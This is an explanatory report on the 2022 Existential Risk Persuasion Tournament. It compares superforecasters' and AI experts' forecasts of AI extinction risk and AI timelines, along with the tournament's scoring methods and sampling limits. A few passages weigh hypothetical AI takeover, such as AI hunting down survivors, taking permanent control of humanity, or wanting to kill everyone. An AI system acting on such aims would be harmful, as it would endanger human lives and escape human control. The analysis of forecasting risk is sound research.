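# AI Timelines and Extinction Risk in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament: Superforecasters and Domain Experts Compared

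## How the 2022 tournament worked

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022 to forecast threats to humanity. The 169 participants were either specialists in AI, nuclear war, pandemics or climate change, or "superforecasters", generalists with a record of accurate predictions about ordinary world events. They put probabilities on events such as human extinction by 2100, wrote down their reasons, and argued with one another.

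Some of the sharpest disagreement was about AI. Superforecasters gave AI a much lower chance of causing human extinction by 2100 than the AI specialists did (0.38% against 3%), and they expected advanced AI to arrive later (2060 against 2046). Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive are called "AI timelines". The two disagreements seem related, since a technology that arrives later has less time to do harm before 2100, but it is hard to say whether they are. The answer depends partly on what FRI asked people and what it paid them for.

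### Why FRI ran it

Karger and Tetlock applied for the grant in the summer of 2021. The philosopher Toby Ord had recently published *The Precipice*, and many people were citing its table of his own estimates of the risk to humanity from AI, engineered pandemics and other sources. COVID-19 had also just made catastrophe feel less hypothetical. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger said that he and Tetlock looked for a systematic survey of such estimates but found only a quick poll from a conference and some scattered reports. Definitions in that literature ranged from AI having some bad effect to AI killing everyone, so the numbers were not comparable.

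Forecasting tournaments normally score participants once the outcomes are known, but nobody can do this for extinction by 2100. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022), a design paper from before the tournament, described a trade-off between rigour and relevance. Questions that resolve soon may have little bearing on extinction, while the questions that matter most resolve too late to inform decisions. The paper proposed using both kinds, with short-run questions scored in the ordinary way and long-run questions scored by rewarding forecasters for predicting one another's forecasts.

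According to its report *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute wanted to find out whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, and whether short-term accuracy has any link to long-term forecasts. If the people who are right about the next few years also tend to think extinction unlikely, that would be some reason to side with them about 2100, though not a conclusive one.

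### Who took part

The word "superforecaster" comes from the Good Judgment Project, a team that Tetlock helped lead in a competition run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. From 2011 IARPA posed about 100 to 150 questions a year on world events, and the project recruited thousands of people to answer them. Each year it gave the top 1% of its forecasters the title of superforecaster (*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, 2014).

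The project measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, and one who gave it 30% scores 0.49. Competing for the top of a leaderboard can weaken the incentive to report honestly, because a forecaster who gambles on extreme numbers will sometimes come first. Still, Karger points to research showing that superforecasters stay accurate over time on short-run questions, which is hard to attribute to luck.

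The case for trusting superforecasters rests on their track record, which covers things like elections, gold prices and protests over a year or two. Most of the evidence about good forecasting comes from questions where the right answer lies between 20% and 80%. Very little research exists on whether anyone can tell a one-in-a-thousand event from a one-in-a-million event, because almost none of these events happen and so nobody learns whose estimate was right.

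The case for trusting the experts is that they know the subject. If AI is changing so fast that only people at the frontier understand where it is heading, then a good forecasting record on geopolitics may not carry over to AI, and a sensible outsider would defer to the specialists. Karger laid out both arguments to Rodriguez and Harris and declined to pick a side. He also warned against settling on an estimate between the two, since both groups could be wrong in the same direction.

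To find experts, FRI wrote to people in academic labs, industry and think tanks and asked its professional contacts to pass the invitation on. Recruits needed at least three free hours a week for 12 to 16 weeks, and the advertised pay was $2,000 to $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy. About 500 people applied. Research assistants judged whether each applicant was an expert and in which field. FRI chose experts roughly in proportion to the number of questions on each topic, so it took more AI specialists than climate specialists, and only about ten people who worked on nuclear risk.

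On an AI question, "domain experts" means only the AI specialists. A biosecurity researcher's forecast about AI belongs to the larger pool of "all experts".

Karger calls the result "in many ways a convenience sample", and selection may have biased the forecasts in either direction. The most worried experts may have been too busy trying to reduce the risk to spend about 50 hours on the project, which would make the expert forecasts too low as a picture of the field. Karger doubts that this effect is large, since the forecasts resemble those in earlier expert surveys. Three superforecasters told him that they would rather not join because they thought the experts were simply wrong and the risks not worth discussing. The absence of such skeptics would make the superforecasters' numbers too high. Both effects would shrink the measured gap between the groups, but others could easily widen it.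 For example, an expert who signs up to spend months debating the end of the world is presumably more open to the idea than a typical machine-learning researcher, while signing up is much less unusual for a superforecaster. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with about a fifth of the superforecasters.

The tournament had 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. FRI's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reverses these two numbers, unlike other FRI texts. The reversed numbers must be wrong, because 88 superforecasters answered the question about AI extinction. The error does not affect any of the forecasts.

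### The four stages

The XPT had 59 questions, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (Clancy 2023). All participants had to answer the core questions, which covered the probability that AI, nuclear war and other sources would cause a catastrophe or extinction by 2030, 2050 and 2100. Participants also got a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions, such as how much the largest AI training run would cost, and could answer more. Some answered all of them.

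In the first stage, participants worked alone and entered forecasts without seeing anyone else's, so their forecasts from this stage show what they believed before the tournament could influence them.

FRI then put superforecasters and experts into separate teams. Expert teams mixed subjects, so an AI specialist might share a team with someone who studied pandemics. Team members could now read and question one another's forecasts, and each person revised their own.

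In the third stage, each superforecaster team joined an expert team, and the two groups talked with each other for the first time. Every participant again submitted individual forecasts afterwards, so nobody had to accept a group number they disagreed with.

In the last stage, teams reviewed other teams' forecasts and updated their own if they learned something new. A mixed team that had reached an unusual position through discussion could discover that no other team shared it. Forecasting closed on 31 October 2022.

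At every stage, FRI asked forecasters for both a number and a rationale, a written explanation of why they thought the number was right. Each team's rationale for a question combined its members' arguments, including those for a higher or lower figure, so that outsiders could understand the reasons for the team's forecasts. Participants wrote more than five million words over four months.

This order of events makes it possible to follow a person's forecast from private opinion, through conversation with allies, to conversation with opponents. This works properly only for the core questions, because FRI spread 45 shorter-run questions over random selections of people, and too few participants gave both an early and a late answer to any one of them. Karger concedes that this was a flaw, and FRI reports only the final forecasts for those questions.

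### Incentives

For the short-run questions, FRI could pay for accuracy in the usual way. It set aside grant money for bonuses in 2024 and 2030, calculated with a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives forecasters the best expected result when they report honestly.

The Brier score is one such rule. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability *p* and reports *r*. Their expected penalty is *p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*², which simplifies to *p*(1 − *p*) + (*r* − *p*)². The report affects only the second term, which is smallest, at zero, when *r* equals *p*, so forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting the probability they believe.

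This scheme doesn't work for extinction by 2100, for two reasons. First, forecasters would be paid decades late, and nobody would be left to collect if extinction happened. Second, even if the outcome were known next week, the penalty for misreporting a tiny probability would be tiny. Reporting *r* when one believes *p* adds an expected penalty of (*r* − *p*)². Saying 60% when one believes 50% adds 0.01. Saying 5% when one believes 0.5% adds only about 0.002, although it overstates the risk tenfold. The expert and superforecaster forecasts of AI extinction differ by a similar margin. Karger and his co-authors had listed the choice of a scoring rule for tail risks among the main difficulties in their design paper.

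FRI also rewarded persuasion. Teammates voted on who had written the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash prizes. This is a decent way to make people write clearly and engage with each other, but like any popularity vote, it can reward a false argument that the team enjoys.

### Reciprocal scoring

For dates after 2030, FRI used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting other forecasters' answers. In the version that Karger and colleagues described in 2022, the organiser randomly assigns highly accurate forecasters to separate teams, and each team tries to predict the median of the other's answers. The teams can be scored as soon as both have answered, even if the outcome is 80 years off.

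Asking forecasters to predict other people's answers can provide information about the world. Suppose a forecaster must predict the median answer of a careful team that she cannot contact. She knows that the team has the same evidence as she does and wants to get the answer right. Her best guess at its answer is therefore the one she would reach herself by working hard at the question, so she may as well do that work and report the result.

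The argument holds only if the other team is good. Karger gives the example of a passer-by in New York: anyone who had to predict a random stranger's view of a complicated question would probably just say 50%. The rules must also stop teams from scoring well without honest effort. Teams that can talk to each other can agree on a number, and teams that expect each other to be lazy can both choose an obvious round figure and score perfectly. Game theorists call either arrangement an equilibrium, because no player gains by changing course alone. The organisers therefore have to design the game so that honest effort is the only equilibrium.

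The XPT used a modified form of reciprocal scoring. On each long-run question, participants first gave their own belief, with no payment for accuracy. They then predicted what the superforecasters and the experts in that field would say, and their reward depended on how close these two predictions were to the groups' actual answers.

Suppose, as an invented example, that five superforecasters put the chance of some disaster at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1% and 10%, with a median of 0.5%. Five experts say 0.5%, 2%, 3%, 8% and 30%, with a median of 3%. Two other participants, Ann and Ben, cannot see any of these figures. To keep the sums easy, assume the penalty is the squared error in percentage points.

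| | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Own belief | 4% | 0.3% |
| Prediction of the superforecasters' median (actually 0.5%) | 2% | 0.5% |
| Prediction of the experts' median (actually 3%) | 4% | 2.5% |
| Penalty | 1.5² + 1² = 3.25 | 0² + 0.5² = 0.25 |

Ben does much better because he understood both camps, while Ann overestimated how worried both were, especially the superforecasters. The first row isn't used in the calculation, so Ann could change her own belief to 40% and her penalty would still be 3.25. Whether the disaster happens doesn't matter either. If the true risk were 4%, Ann's own belief would be exactly right and she would still lose.

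Suppose another forecaster, Cara, has found a sound new argument that the risk is 10%. If she expects the others to find it too, she should predict high medians. If she thinks they have missed it, she does best to predict the low medians she expects from them, so her paid answers won't reflect the argument. Reciprocal scoring can reward effort, knowledge of the arguments in circulation, and an accurate understanding of people one disagrees with. But it cannot reward someone for being right when the whole reference group is wrong, which is the case one would most like to detect with extinction risk.

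The evidence for reciprocal scoring is encouraging, but none of it tests forecasts about 2100. FRI's researchers split 1,500 members of the public into three equal groups to answer short-run questions. One group simply gave opinions, one earned money for accuracy, and one earned money for matching a panel of superforecasters. Both paid groups beat the unpaid one and did about equally well. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of such techniques, reports that the matching group did slightly worse than the group paid for accuracy, but the difference was not statistically significant. It also notes that this set-up was not quite reciprocal scoring, because the panel was a separate set of skilled forecasters who did not have to predict anyone in return. A second study used an outcome that nobody can observe, so it could only demonstrate the procedure.

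The XPT's version departs further from the theory. A participant who must predict two groups' forecasts, and expects them to differ, cannot be giving her own view in both answers. The paid answers therefore mostly measure how well people understand each other. That is useful, and Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) used these answers in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* to show that the strongest proponents of AI risk overestimated other people's long-range AI forecasts.

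FRI's headline figures, including the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, come from the first answer, which carried no reward for accuracy. FRI chose this partly because earlier surveys of existential risk had also just asked people what they thought. The choice is reasonable, but it makes the most cited part of the tournament, in this respect, a careful opinion survey of people who had spent months on the subject.

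### Catastrophe, extinction and medians

The organisers spent about six months on definitions, some of which ran to several pages. The XPT defines a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10% of humans within five years, which would be over 800 million people in a world population of eight billion. An AI catastrophe is one that AI causes. Humanity counts as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people remain alive.

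These definitions are precise enough that two people who disagree about a probability are disagreeing about the same event, but they exclude some bad outcomes. A slow decline over fifty years would not count as a catastrophe, however many people it killed. A future in which AI systems take permanent control and humans live on under them would count as neither a catastrophe nor an extinction, although many people who worry about AI have that outcome in mind.

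The format of a question also affects estimates of small probabilities. FRI also surveyed members of the public, and when it asked them for extinction risks as odds ("1 in X") instead of percentages, their answers dropped by about six orders of magnitude. Superforecasters and AI specialists are probably less affected by the format, but it is not known how much less.

FRI summarises each group by its median, the forecast with as many answers above it as below. With forecasts like these, a single person can greatly change the mean. For example, forecasts of 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1% and 40% have a median of 0.5% and a mean of about 8.4%. If the last forecast were 90%, the mean would rise to about 18.4% and the median would not change.

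The median is steady, but it completely hides the worried minority, which might matter a good deal to someone weighing the expected number of deaths. Medians are also awkward to do arithmetic with. The XPT's disagreement over AI is usually stated as the difference between two groups' medians, and that difference can be large even when many individuals in one group agree with many in the other.

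## The two gaps in the forecasts of October 2022

FRI's results are the forecasts that stood when the tournament closed. On AI, the gap between superforecasters and domain experts depends a good deal on the date and on the wording of the question.

### The extinction-risk gap

Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results together with FRI, gives these medians for AI extinction and AI catastrophe:

| Event | Group | n | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
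|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI extinction | Superforecasters | 88 | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction | Domain experts | 29 | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters | 88 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe | Domain experts | 30 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

The experts' probability of extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters' (1 in 33 against 1 in 263). The ratio is much larger for the earlier dates, about 37 for 2050 and 200 for 2030. But the gap in percentage points grows with time, from 0.02 in 2030 to 1.1 in 2050 and 2.6 in 2100. The percentage-point gap is probably more useful for deciding how much to spend on prevention, while the ratio better shows how differently the two groups picture the future.

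The groups also spread the risk of AI extinction differently over the century. Experts placed about a third of their risk before 2050, while superforecasters placed only about a twelfth of theirs there. This is roughly what one would expect, since superforecasters think advanced AI is further off.

FRI did not ask how likely an AI catastrophe is to end in extinction, but dividing the median extinction forecast by the median catastrophe forecast gives 18% for superforecasters and 25% for domain experts. These are rough estimates, since the median of a ratio need not equal the ratio of the medians. The two results are fairly close, so most of the eightfold gap in extinction forecasts comes from disagreement over whether AI will kill a tenth of humanity (a factor of 5.6). Disagreement over whether such a catastrophe would then lead to extinction adds a factor of only 1.4.

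Both percentages are high compared with nuclear war, where the same division for superforecasters gives less than 2%. Scott Alexander, writing on his blog Astral Codex Ten, suggested that AI stands out because it could deliberately hunt down survivors, while people in bunkers or on remote islands would live through a nuclear exchange. Several teams doubted that an AI would hunt down survivors. One pointed out that about two million people live in the Sahara and that uncontacted tribes have about ten thousand members, twice the extinction threshold. Another compared such people to raccoons, arguing that they pose no threat to an AI, so it would have no reason to spend resources on exterminating them. Other forecasters replied that an AI might make the planet uninhabitable as a side effect of something else, and so would not need to seek out survivors.

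### AI beside the other risks

The superforecasters did not think of AI as the most likely cause of a catastrophe. These are their medians for 2100:

| Cause | Catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% |
| Natural events other than disease | 0.05% | 0.0043% |
| All causes together | 9.05% | 1% |

Superforecasters considered a nuclear catastrophe almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, but AI extinction five times as likely as nuclear extinction. Hadshar describes their probability of AI extinction as roughly an order of magnitude higher than that of nuclear extinction for both 2050 and 2100. This overstates the ratio, which is three for 2050 and five for 2100. For 2030, superforecasters thought nuclear extinction ten times as likely as AI extinction.

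Superforecasters put the chance of extinction from all causes at 1%, and experts from all fields put it at 6%. Experts gave the higher figure on most questions, not only those about AI, but the disagreement was greatest on AI, as Hadshar notes in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* Experts put the chance of a major natural pandemic at 8% and superforecasters put it at 4%, while the two groups largely agreed on global warming.

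Alexander's explanation is that both groups can extrapolate from history when there is some, but global nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI, which they disagreed about, have no precedent. This is plausible, but it can't be the full explanation, because artificial general intelligence (AGI) is also unprecedented and the groups nearly agreed on whether it will exist by 2100.

Although their risk forecasts differed eightfold, superforecasters and experts did not clearly differ in their priorities. In surveys before and after the tournament, FRI asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the threats. Both groups gave AI the largest share of each in both surveys. FRI also asked how they would divide $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet spending anything on these risks. In the later survey, superforecasters put nuclear weapons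 first and AI second. Hadshar thinks they may have regarded AI as underfunded at the margin, even though they would spend less on it than on nuclear risk overall.

### The timeline gap

FRI measured timelines with several questions, which set quite different bars. The most concrete concerned "advanced AI". Participants had to name the year in which the first single AI system meeting all of these conditions would be trained, tested and publicly known:

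- It reliably passes a two-hour adversarial Turing test, a conversation in which judges try hard to tell the machine from a human.
- It is highly competent at answering questions across diverse fields of expertise.
- It does well on the interview-level problems in APPS, a collection of programming exercises.
- It can learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from at most 100 hours of real-time play.

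A single system has to pass all four tests, so the date depends on whichever test AI passes last. Four specialised systems that each passed one test would not count. The system does not need to have any effect on the economy.

FRI also asked for the probability that Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, would affirm by a given year that AGI exists. This avoids a long definition of AGI, but forecasters have to guess Bostrom's standard. He was born in 1973, so an answer about 2100 is mostly a guess about whether AI will by then be good enough to satisfy someone like him.

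On economic effects, FRI asked whether world real GDP in any year up to 2100 will exceed the highest figure for any earlier full year by more than 15%. Because the comparison is with the previous peak, a rebound from a depression would not count. The world economy usually grows by about 3% a year, so this would be roughly five times the normal growth rate.

| | Superforecasters | All experts | Domain experts |
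|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI: median year | 2060 | 2046 | 2046 |
| Advanced AI: 90% range | 2035–2120 | 2029–2097 | 2029–2100 |
| *Number answering* | *32–34* | *23–24* | *9* |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% | 46% |
| by 2100 | 74.8% | 85% | 87% |
| *Number answering* | *27–32* | *12–15* | *5* |
| World growth above 15% in some year by 2100 | 2.75% | 19% | 25% |
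| *Number answering* | *at least 34* | *at least 10* | *5* |

The number of respondents is sometimes given as a range because not everyone gave a forecast for every year or every percentile. The domain experts' figure for growth comes from the five who also took part in FRI's follow-up survey.

The 90% ranges for advanced AI reflect participants' own uncertainty. Each person gave a 5th and a 95th percentile along with a best guess, and FRI took the group median of each. The typical superforecaster's range easily includes the experts' median of 2046, and the typical expert's range includes the superforecasters' median of 2060, so the 14-year gap is small compared with the uncertainty both groups reported.

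The gap looks wider on the Bostrom question. Under the crude assumption that the probability rises in a straight line between 2050 and 2100, the superforecasters reach 50% around 2077 and the domain experts around 2055. The experts' date is close to their date for advanced AI. The superforecasters' two dates are 17 years apart, so they seem to think that a system could pass all four tests and still fall well short of what Bostrom would call AGI.

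Both groups gave later dates than forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site. On the day the XPT closed, Metaculus forecasters gave even odds of an easier version of general AI by 2028 and a harder one by 2040. The XPT's four tests fall between the two in difficulty. Hadshar cites three surveys of AI researchers from 2017 to 2019, which gave median dates between 2060 and 2068 for machines that outperform humans at every task. That is a harder standard than the XPT's, so the domain experts' earlier date of 2046 was not greatly out of line with their field.

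The superforecasters' timelines can be checked indirectly against their answers to other questions. FRI also asked about the future price of computing, spending on the largest training runs and improvements in algorithms. These are inputs to a model by Ajeya Cotra, which estimates when developers will be able to afford enough computation to train an AI as consequential as the Industrial Revolution. With the superforecasters' medians as inputs, the model gives a probability of about 3% by 2030, 20% by 2050 and 61% by 2100. Cotra's own figures from 2020 were 8%, 46% and 78%.

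The result for 2050 nearly matches the 20.5% that superforecasters gave on the Bostrom question, which is weak evidence that the strange wording did not distort their answer much. It is weak because the model still uses Cotra's assumptions about how much computation is needed, and nobody asked the superforecasters whether they accepted them.

### Near agreement on AGI, wide disagreement on its effects

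By 2100 the two groups almost agree that AGI will exist, yet they remain eightfold apart on extinction. Dividing the domain experts' median by the superforecasters' median at each date makes the contrast plain:

| Experts' median ÷ superforecasters' median | 2030 | 2050 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom affirms AGI | 9 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| AI extinction | 200 | 37 | 8 |

If AI can cause extinction only once AGI exists, the probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 is the probability of AGI by 2100 multiplied by the probability of extinction given AGI. Dividing each group's extinction forecast by its AGI forecast therefore gives its probability of extinction given AGI, which is about 0.5% for superforecasters (0.38% / 74.8%) and about 3.4% for domain experts (3% / 87%). If the superforecasters adopted the experts' 87% for AGI but kept their own probability of extinction given AGI, their extinction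 forecast would rise only from 0.38% to 0.44%.

This calculation has two problems. Only about a third of the superforecasters who answered the extinction question also answered the Bostrom question, and only five domain experts did. The calculation also ignores when AGI arrives. Forecasters who expect AGI in 2050 and those who expect it in 2090 would both say it will exist by 2100, but the first group allows fifty years for something to go wrong and the second only ten. This difference must account for some of the gap that remains after the division. Asking people directly for their conditional risk is a better method, but FRI did so only in the follow-up survey.

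Alexander reached a similar view by breaking extinction into steps. Someone has to build human-level AI, the AI has to want to kill all humans, and it has to succeed. He noted that most participants accepted the first step, so they mainly disagreed about whether a catastrophe would follow. The tournament had no question about superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), which Alexander considers the crucial stage. He guessed that the superforecasters might be split about evenly on whether human-level AI leads to it. Such a split would explain why they gave lower odds of catastrophe than Metaculus did, even if they were no more optimistic about controlling AI. He did not think it could explain their low odds of extinction. Alexander called all of this guesswork, and it relied on Metaculus questions that other people had answered.

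The growth forecasts support the idea that the groups disagree about how much AGI would change. Superforecasters gave a 74.8% chance of AGI by 2100 but only a 2.75% chance of world growth ever exceeding 15%, so a typical superforecaster expects AGI to arrive and the economy to carry on more or less as usual. Domain experts gave a 25% chance of such growth, about nine times the superforecasters' figure, which is close to the ratio for extinction. Forecasting GDP doesn't require a view on whether AI would want to kill people, so disagreement about AI's motives can't explain this gap.

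Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, had the same impression from the discussions. He guessed that about half of the disagreement over whether AI would have a big impact this century was about how powerful AI would become. FRI doubts that superforecasters were mainly expecting another "AI winter", a period in which progress stalls. The two groups' forecasts hardly differed on three questions about AI's scores on standard benchmarks in 2030.

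### How firm the medians are

Every domain-expert figure in the timelines table comes from only a few people. Nine gave a date for advanced AI and five answered the Bostrom question, so the 87% is the median of five answers.

If the five were a random draw from a large population of AI specialists, each would have an even chance of being above the population's median. The chance that all five were on the same side of it would be 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 6%, and in that case even the range from their lowest answer to their highest would miss it. With nine people, the range from the second-lowest answer to the second-highest would miss the median about 4% of the time. Both figures assume random sampling, but these people were not randomly chosen.

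Having so few experts can make a large difference. On the growth question, five domain experts gave a median of 25% in the tournament, but 23 domain experts gave a median of 5% in the follow-up survey. The superforecasters' median barely moved, from 2.75% to 3%. On the Bostrom question, the answers of all the experts together are a useful check, since they come from at least 12 people in several fields. They gave 45.5% by 2050 and 85% by 2100, almost the same as the five specialists, but only 3% by 2030, compared with the specialists' 9%.

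The extinction forecasts have larger samples, but the superforecasters' median is still sensitive to who is counted. Leaving out the ten superforecasters who did not answer the follow-up survey lowers the group's tournament median from 0.38% to 0.225%. The domain experts' median also falls, from 3% to 2%, so the ratio between the groups stays at about eight or nine.

The reason is that individual answers vary enormously. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, analysed forecasts of AI extinction by 2100 from 163 participants, including both superforecasters and experts. He converted each forecast to an annual risk over the 78 years from 2023. Converted back to the risk by 2100, and excluding answers of exactly zero, the median forecast was about 1%, the 5th percentile was about one in a million, and the 95th percentile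 was 37%. The highest was about 92% and the lowest was one in a hundred billion.

When forecasts vary this much, the summary figure depends heavily on the averaging method. Grilo's mean annual risk is 22 times his geometric mean, which averages the forecasts on a logarithmic scale and so gives very small ones more influence. That ratio is larger than the eightfold gap between the superforecasters and the experts. FRI's medians are a reasonable choice, but another average of the same forecasts could be very different.

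Seven of the 163 forecasters gave AI extinction a probability of zero, and six of those seven were superforecasters. Ten of the 161 answers on nuclear extinction were zero. Five people, all superforecasters, gave zero for extinction from any cause. Grilo calls these answers unreasonable, since nobody can be infinitely confident that humanity will survive, but he supposes that the forecasters meant "astronomically low".

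This is probably right, and the zeros hardly affect the medians. With 88 superforecasters, the median lies between the 44th and 45th answers, and deleting six zeros would shift it by only three places. The zeros are more worrying as a sign that some people took little care. One participant complained afterwards that teammates had given some events a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible, and recalled someone who forecast that fewer than 100 more humans would ever live.

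One way to identify careful forecasters is by their performance on reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what others will say. Hadshar gives separate medians for the top fifth of each group on this measure. For AI extinction by 2100, the median was 0.088% among the 16 superforecasters in the top fifth and 0.24% among the five domain experts. Both are far below their groups' overall medians, and the expert median is less than three times the superforecaster median, compared with eight times for the full groups.

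If skill at reciprocal scoring carries over to accuracy about the distant future, the superforecasters' better scores are a reason to believe their lower forecasts. Hadshar considers that carryover plausible but unproven. Superforecasters did better than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small community who have spent years discussing forecasts with one another, so familiarity may explain their advantage. People with extreme views may also find it harder to guess what everyone else thinks, whether or not those views are right.

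The experts may also share a social circle. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a leading threat to humanity, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Some of the difference between the two groups' forecasts could therefore come from involvement in that movement rather than from expertise or forecasting skill.

### Percentages and odds

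FRI's 2023 working paper on the tournament reports a survey of 912 college graduates, which is the evidence that answers about small probabilities depend on the format of the question. When asked for percentages, the graduates gave a median probability of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI, close to the experts' figures. *Beliefs about the end of humanity* (Coleman, Caviola et al., 2024) also found a median of 5% among Americans for extinction this century, so FRI's 5% was not a fluke of its sample.

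FRI then surveyed members of the same sample with a different method. It showed them ten examples of probabilities written as odds, such as the chance of a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It then asked them to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance" that humanity will be extinct by 2100. The median answer was 1 in 15 million, and for extinction caused by AI it was 1 in 30 million. The estimate of total extinction risk had fallen from 5% by a factor of 750,000, and the estimate for AI had fallen by a factor of 600,000.

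FRI changed both the format and the list of examples, so either could explain the difference between the two answers. People may think differently in odds. Most percentages in daily life lie between about 5% and 95%, so 1% feels tiny, while odds usually come up with lotteries and lightning. Or people may have picked a number near the rarer examples on the list. A cleaner test would show the same examples as percentages to one group and as odds to another. Without that test, it is unclear which answer is closer to what the public believes, if the public has a settled belief at all.

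The tournament's own forecasts, which participants gave as percentages, may have the same problem. An FRI employee, speaking in a personal capacity, replied that the team had thought a lot about framing effects when designing the tournament but had not spent much time on this one, and that its size surprised them. The employee expected a smaller effect on participants because most experts already had considered views on these risks and superforecasters are more used to thinking in probabilities.

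Critics accepted this but pointed out that an effect much smaller than the public's almost millionfold drop could still be large. Suppose that asking for odds lowered superforecasters' answers a thousandfold and experts' ten-thousandfold. The superforecasters' 0.38% would become 0.00038% and the experts' 3% would become 0.0003%. The extinction-risk gap would nearly vanish, and both groups would put AI extinction at only a few chances in a million. If the format instead affected both groups equally, their answers would change but the eightfold ratio would remain. The tournament data cannot distinguish these cases.

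The briefing materials could have had a similar influence. For AI extinction, FRI gave participants seven earlier estimates, four of which were 5%. The experts' median of 3% was close to that, perhaps because the earlier estimates were sensible, because the experts anchored on them, or because both came from the same circle of people. The superforecasters saw the same estimates but ended up at 0.38%, so either they were less influenced by them or they never took the sources seriously.

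Outcomes can't settle the matter either, because events this rare almost never happen. The least trustworthy part of the extinction table is therefore the 2030 column, where the superforecasters' median is exactly one in a million and the ratio between the groups is 200. After the tournament, FRI began a project on better ways to elicit low probabilities. One proposal is to ask people whether a risk is more or less likely than some rare event whose frequency is known, so that they don't have to come up with a number themselves.

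## Four months of discussion and how little changed

FRI arranged the stages so that people with opposite views would spend weeks reading each other's reasons. According to Scott Alexander's *The Extinction Tournament* in Astral Codex Ten, the hope was that experts would contribute knowledge and superforecasters forecasting skill, and that the two groups would settle on good estimates together. They mostly didn't, and *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023) reported "minimal convergence of beliefs". After the discussion, the groups' estimates still differed eightfold on AI extinction and by 14 years on the arrival of advanced AI.

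### Movement between the groups and within them

Karger and colleagues found that neither side materially changed the other's views on the risk from AI in four months. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* adds that few minds changed even among the most active participants, although people could win money by persuading others.

On timelines, FRI published how much the forecasts within each group spread out or drew together. It measured this with the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance between a forecast and the group's average. Hadshar gives these changes over the course of the tournament:

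| Question | Group | People | Change in standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of advanced AI | Superforecasters | 32–34 | −38% |
| Date of advanced AI | Domain experts | 9 | +35% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI | Superforecasters | 27–32 | −42% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI | Domain experts | 5 | +207% |

The superforecasters' forecasts converged on both questions, while the domain experts' apparently diverged. But the experts' rows deserve very little weight, because one person's forecast can greatly change the standard deviation. In an invented example, five experts put the chance of AGI by some year at 40%, 45%, 46%, 50% and 55%, which gives a standard deviation of 5.6 percentage points. If the last expert switches to 85%, the standard deviation rises to 18.1 points, an increase of 222%, even though the other four forecasts and the median of 46% are unchanged.

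Sampling error also makes the measured spread uncertain. Even if forecasts follow a bell curve, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from 0.6 to 2.9 times the measured figure with five people, and from about 0.7 to 1.9 times with nine, so a 35% rise could easily be noise. Some of the change may also come from who was still answering at the end, since about half of the experts left the tournament early.

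The superforecasters' rows are based on around thirty people, which is better, but one person can still have a large effect. For example, their median forecast for AI extinction by 2030 was one in a million, yet FRI reported a standard deviation of 2.6 percentage points. A reader of *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* thought this must be a mistake because the highest forecast on FRI's chart was 10%. Molly Hickman of FRI replied that the chart cut off the most extreme forecasts and that one superforecaster had said 21.9% in the first stage. She called the standard deviation "a little misleading" for forecasts distributed like these.

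If that one person had said 21.9% and the other 87 had said zero, the standard deviation would be 2.3 points, so a single forecast could account for nearly all of the reported figure. If the same person had then come down to 10%, the standard deviation would have dropped by more than half without anyone else changing their forecast. The falls of 38% and 42% on the timeline questions may reflect a broad change of opinion among superforecasters, or a few people abandoning unusual dates.

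The Unjournal (2024), which publishes outside reviews of research, released two evaluations of FRI's working paper. The evaluators wanted more statistical metrics and inference. The Unjournal's staff later used an AI model to compare the working paper with the 2025 journal article. According to that comparison, the article had not adopted this suggestion.

Even if the superforecasters did come to agree more with one another, they could have done so without moving closer to the experts. If three superforecasters named 2040, 2060 and 2080 as the date of advanced AI and, after talking, named 2050, 2060 and 2070, their standard deviation would halve, but an expert who said 2046 would be as far from their median as before. The expert's date would also be earlier than all three of theirs, when before it was later than one. In the tournament, a 38% fall in spread makes a 14-year gap about 1.6 times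 as large relative to the superforecasters' own differences.

### What the teams argued about

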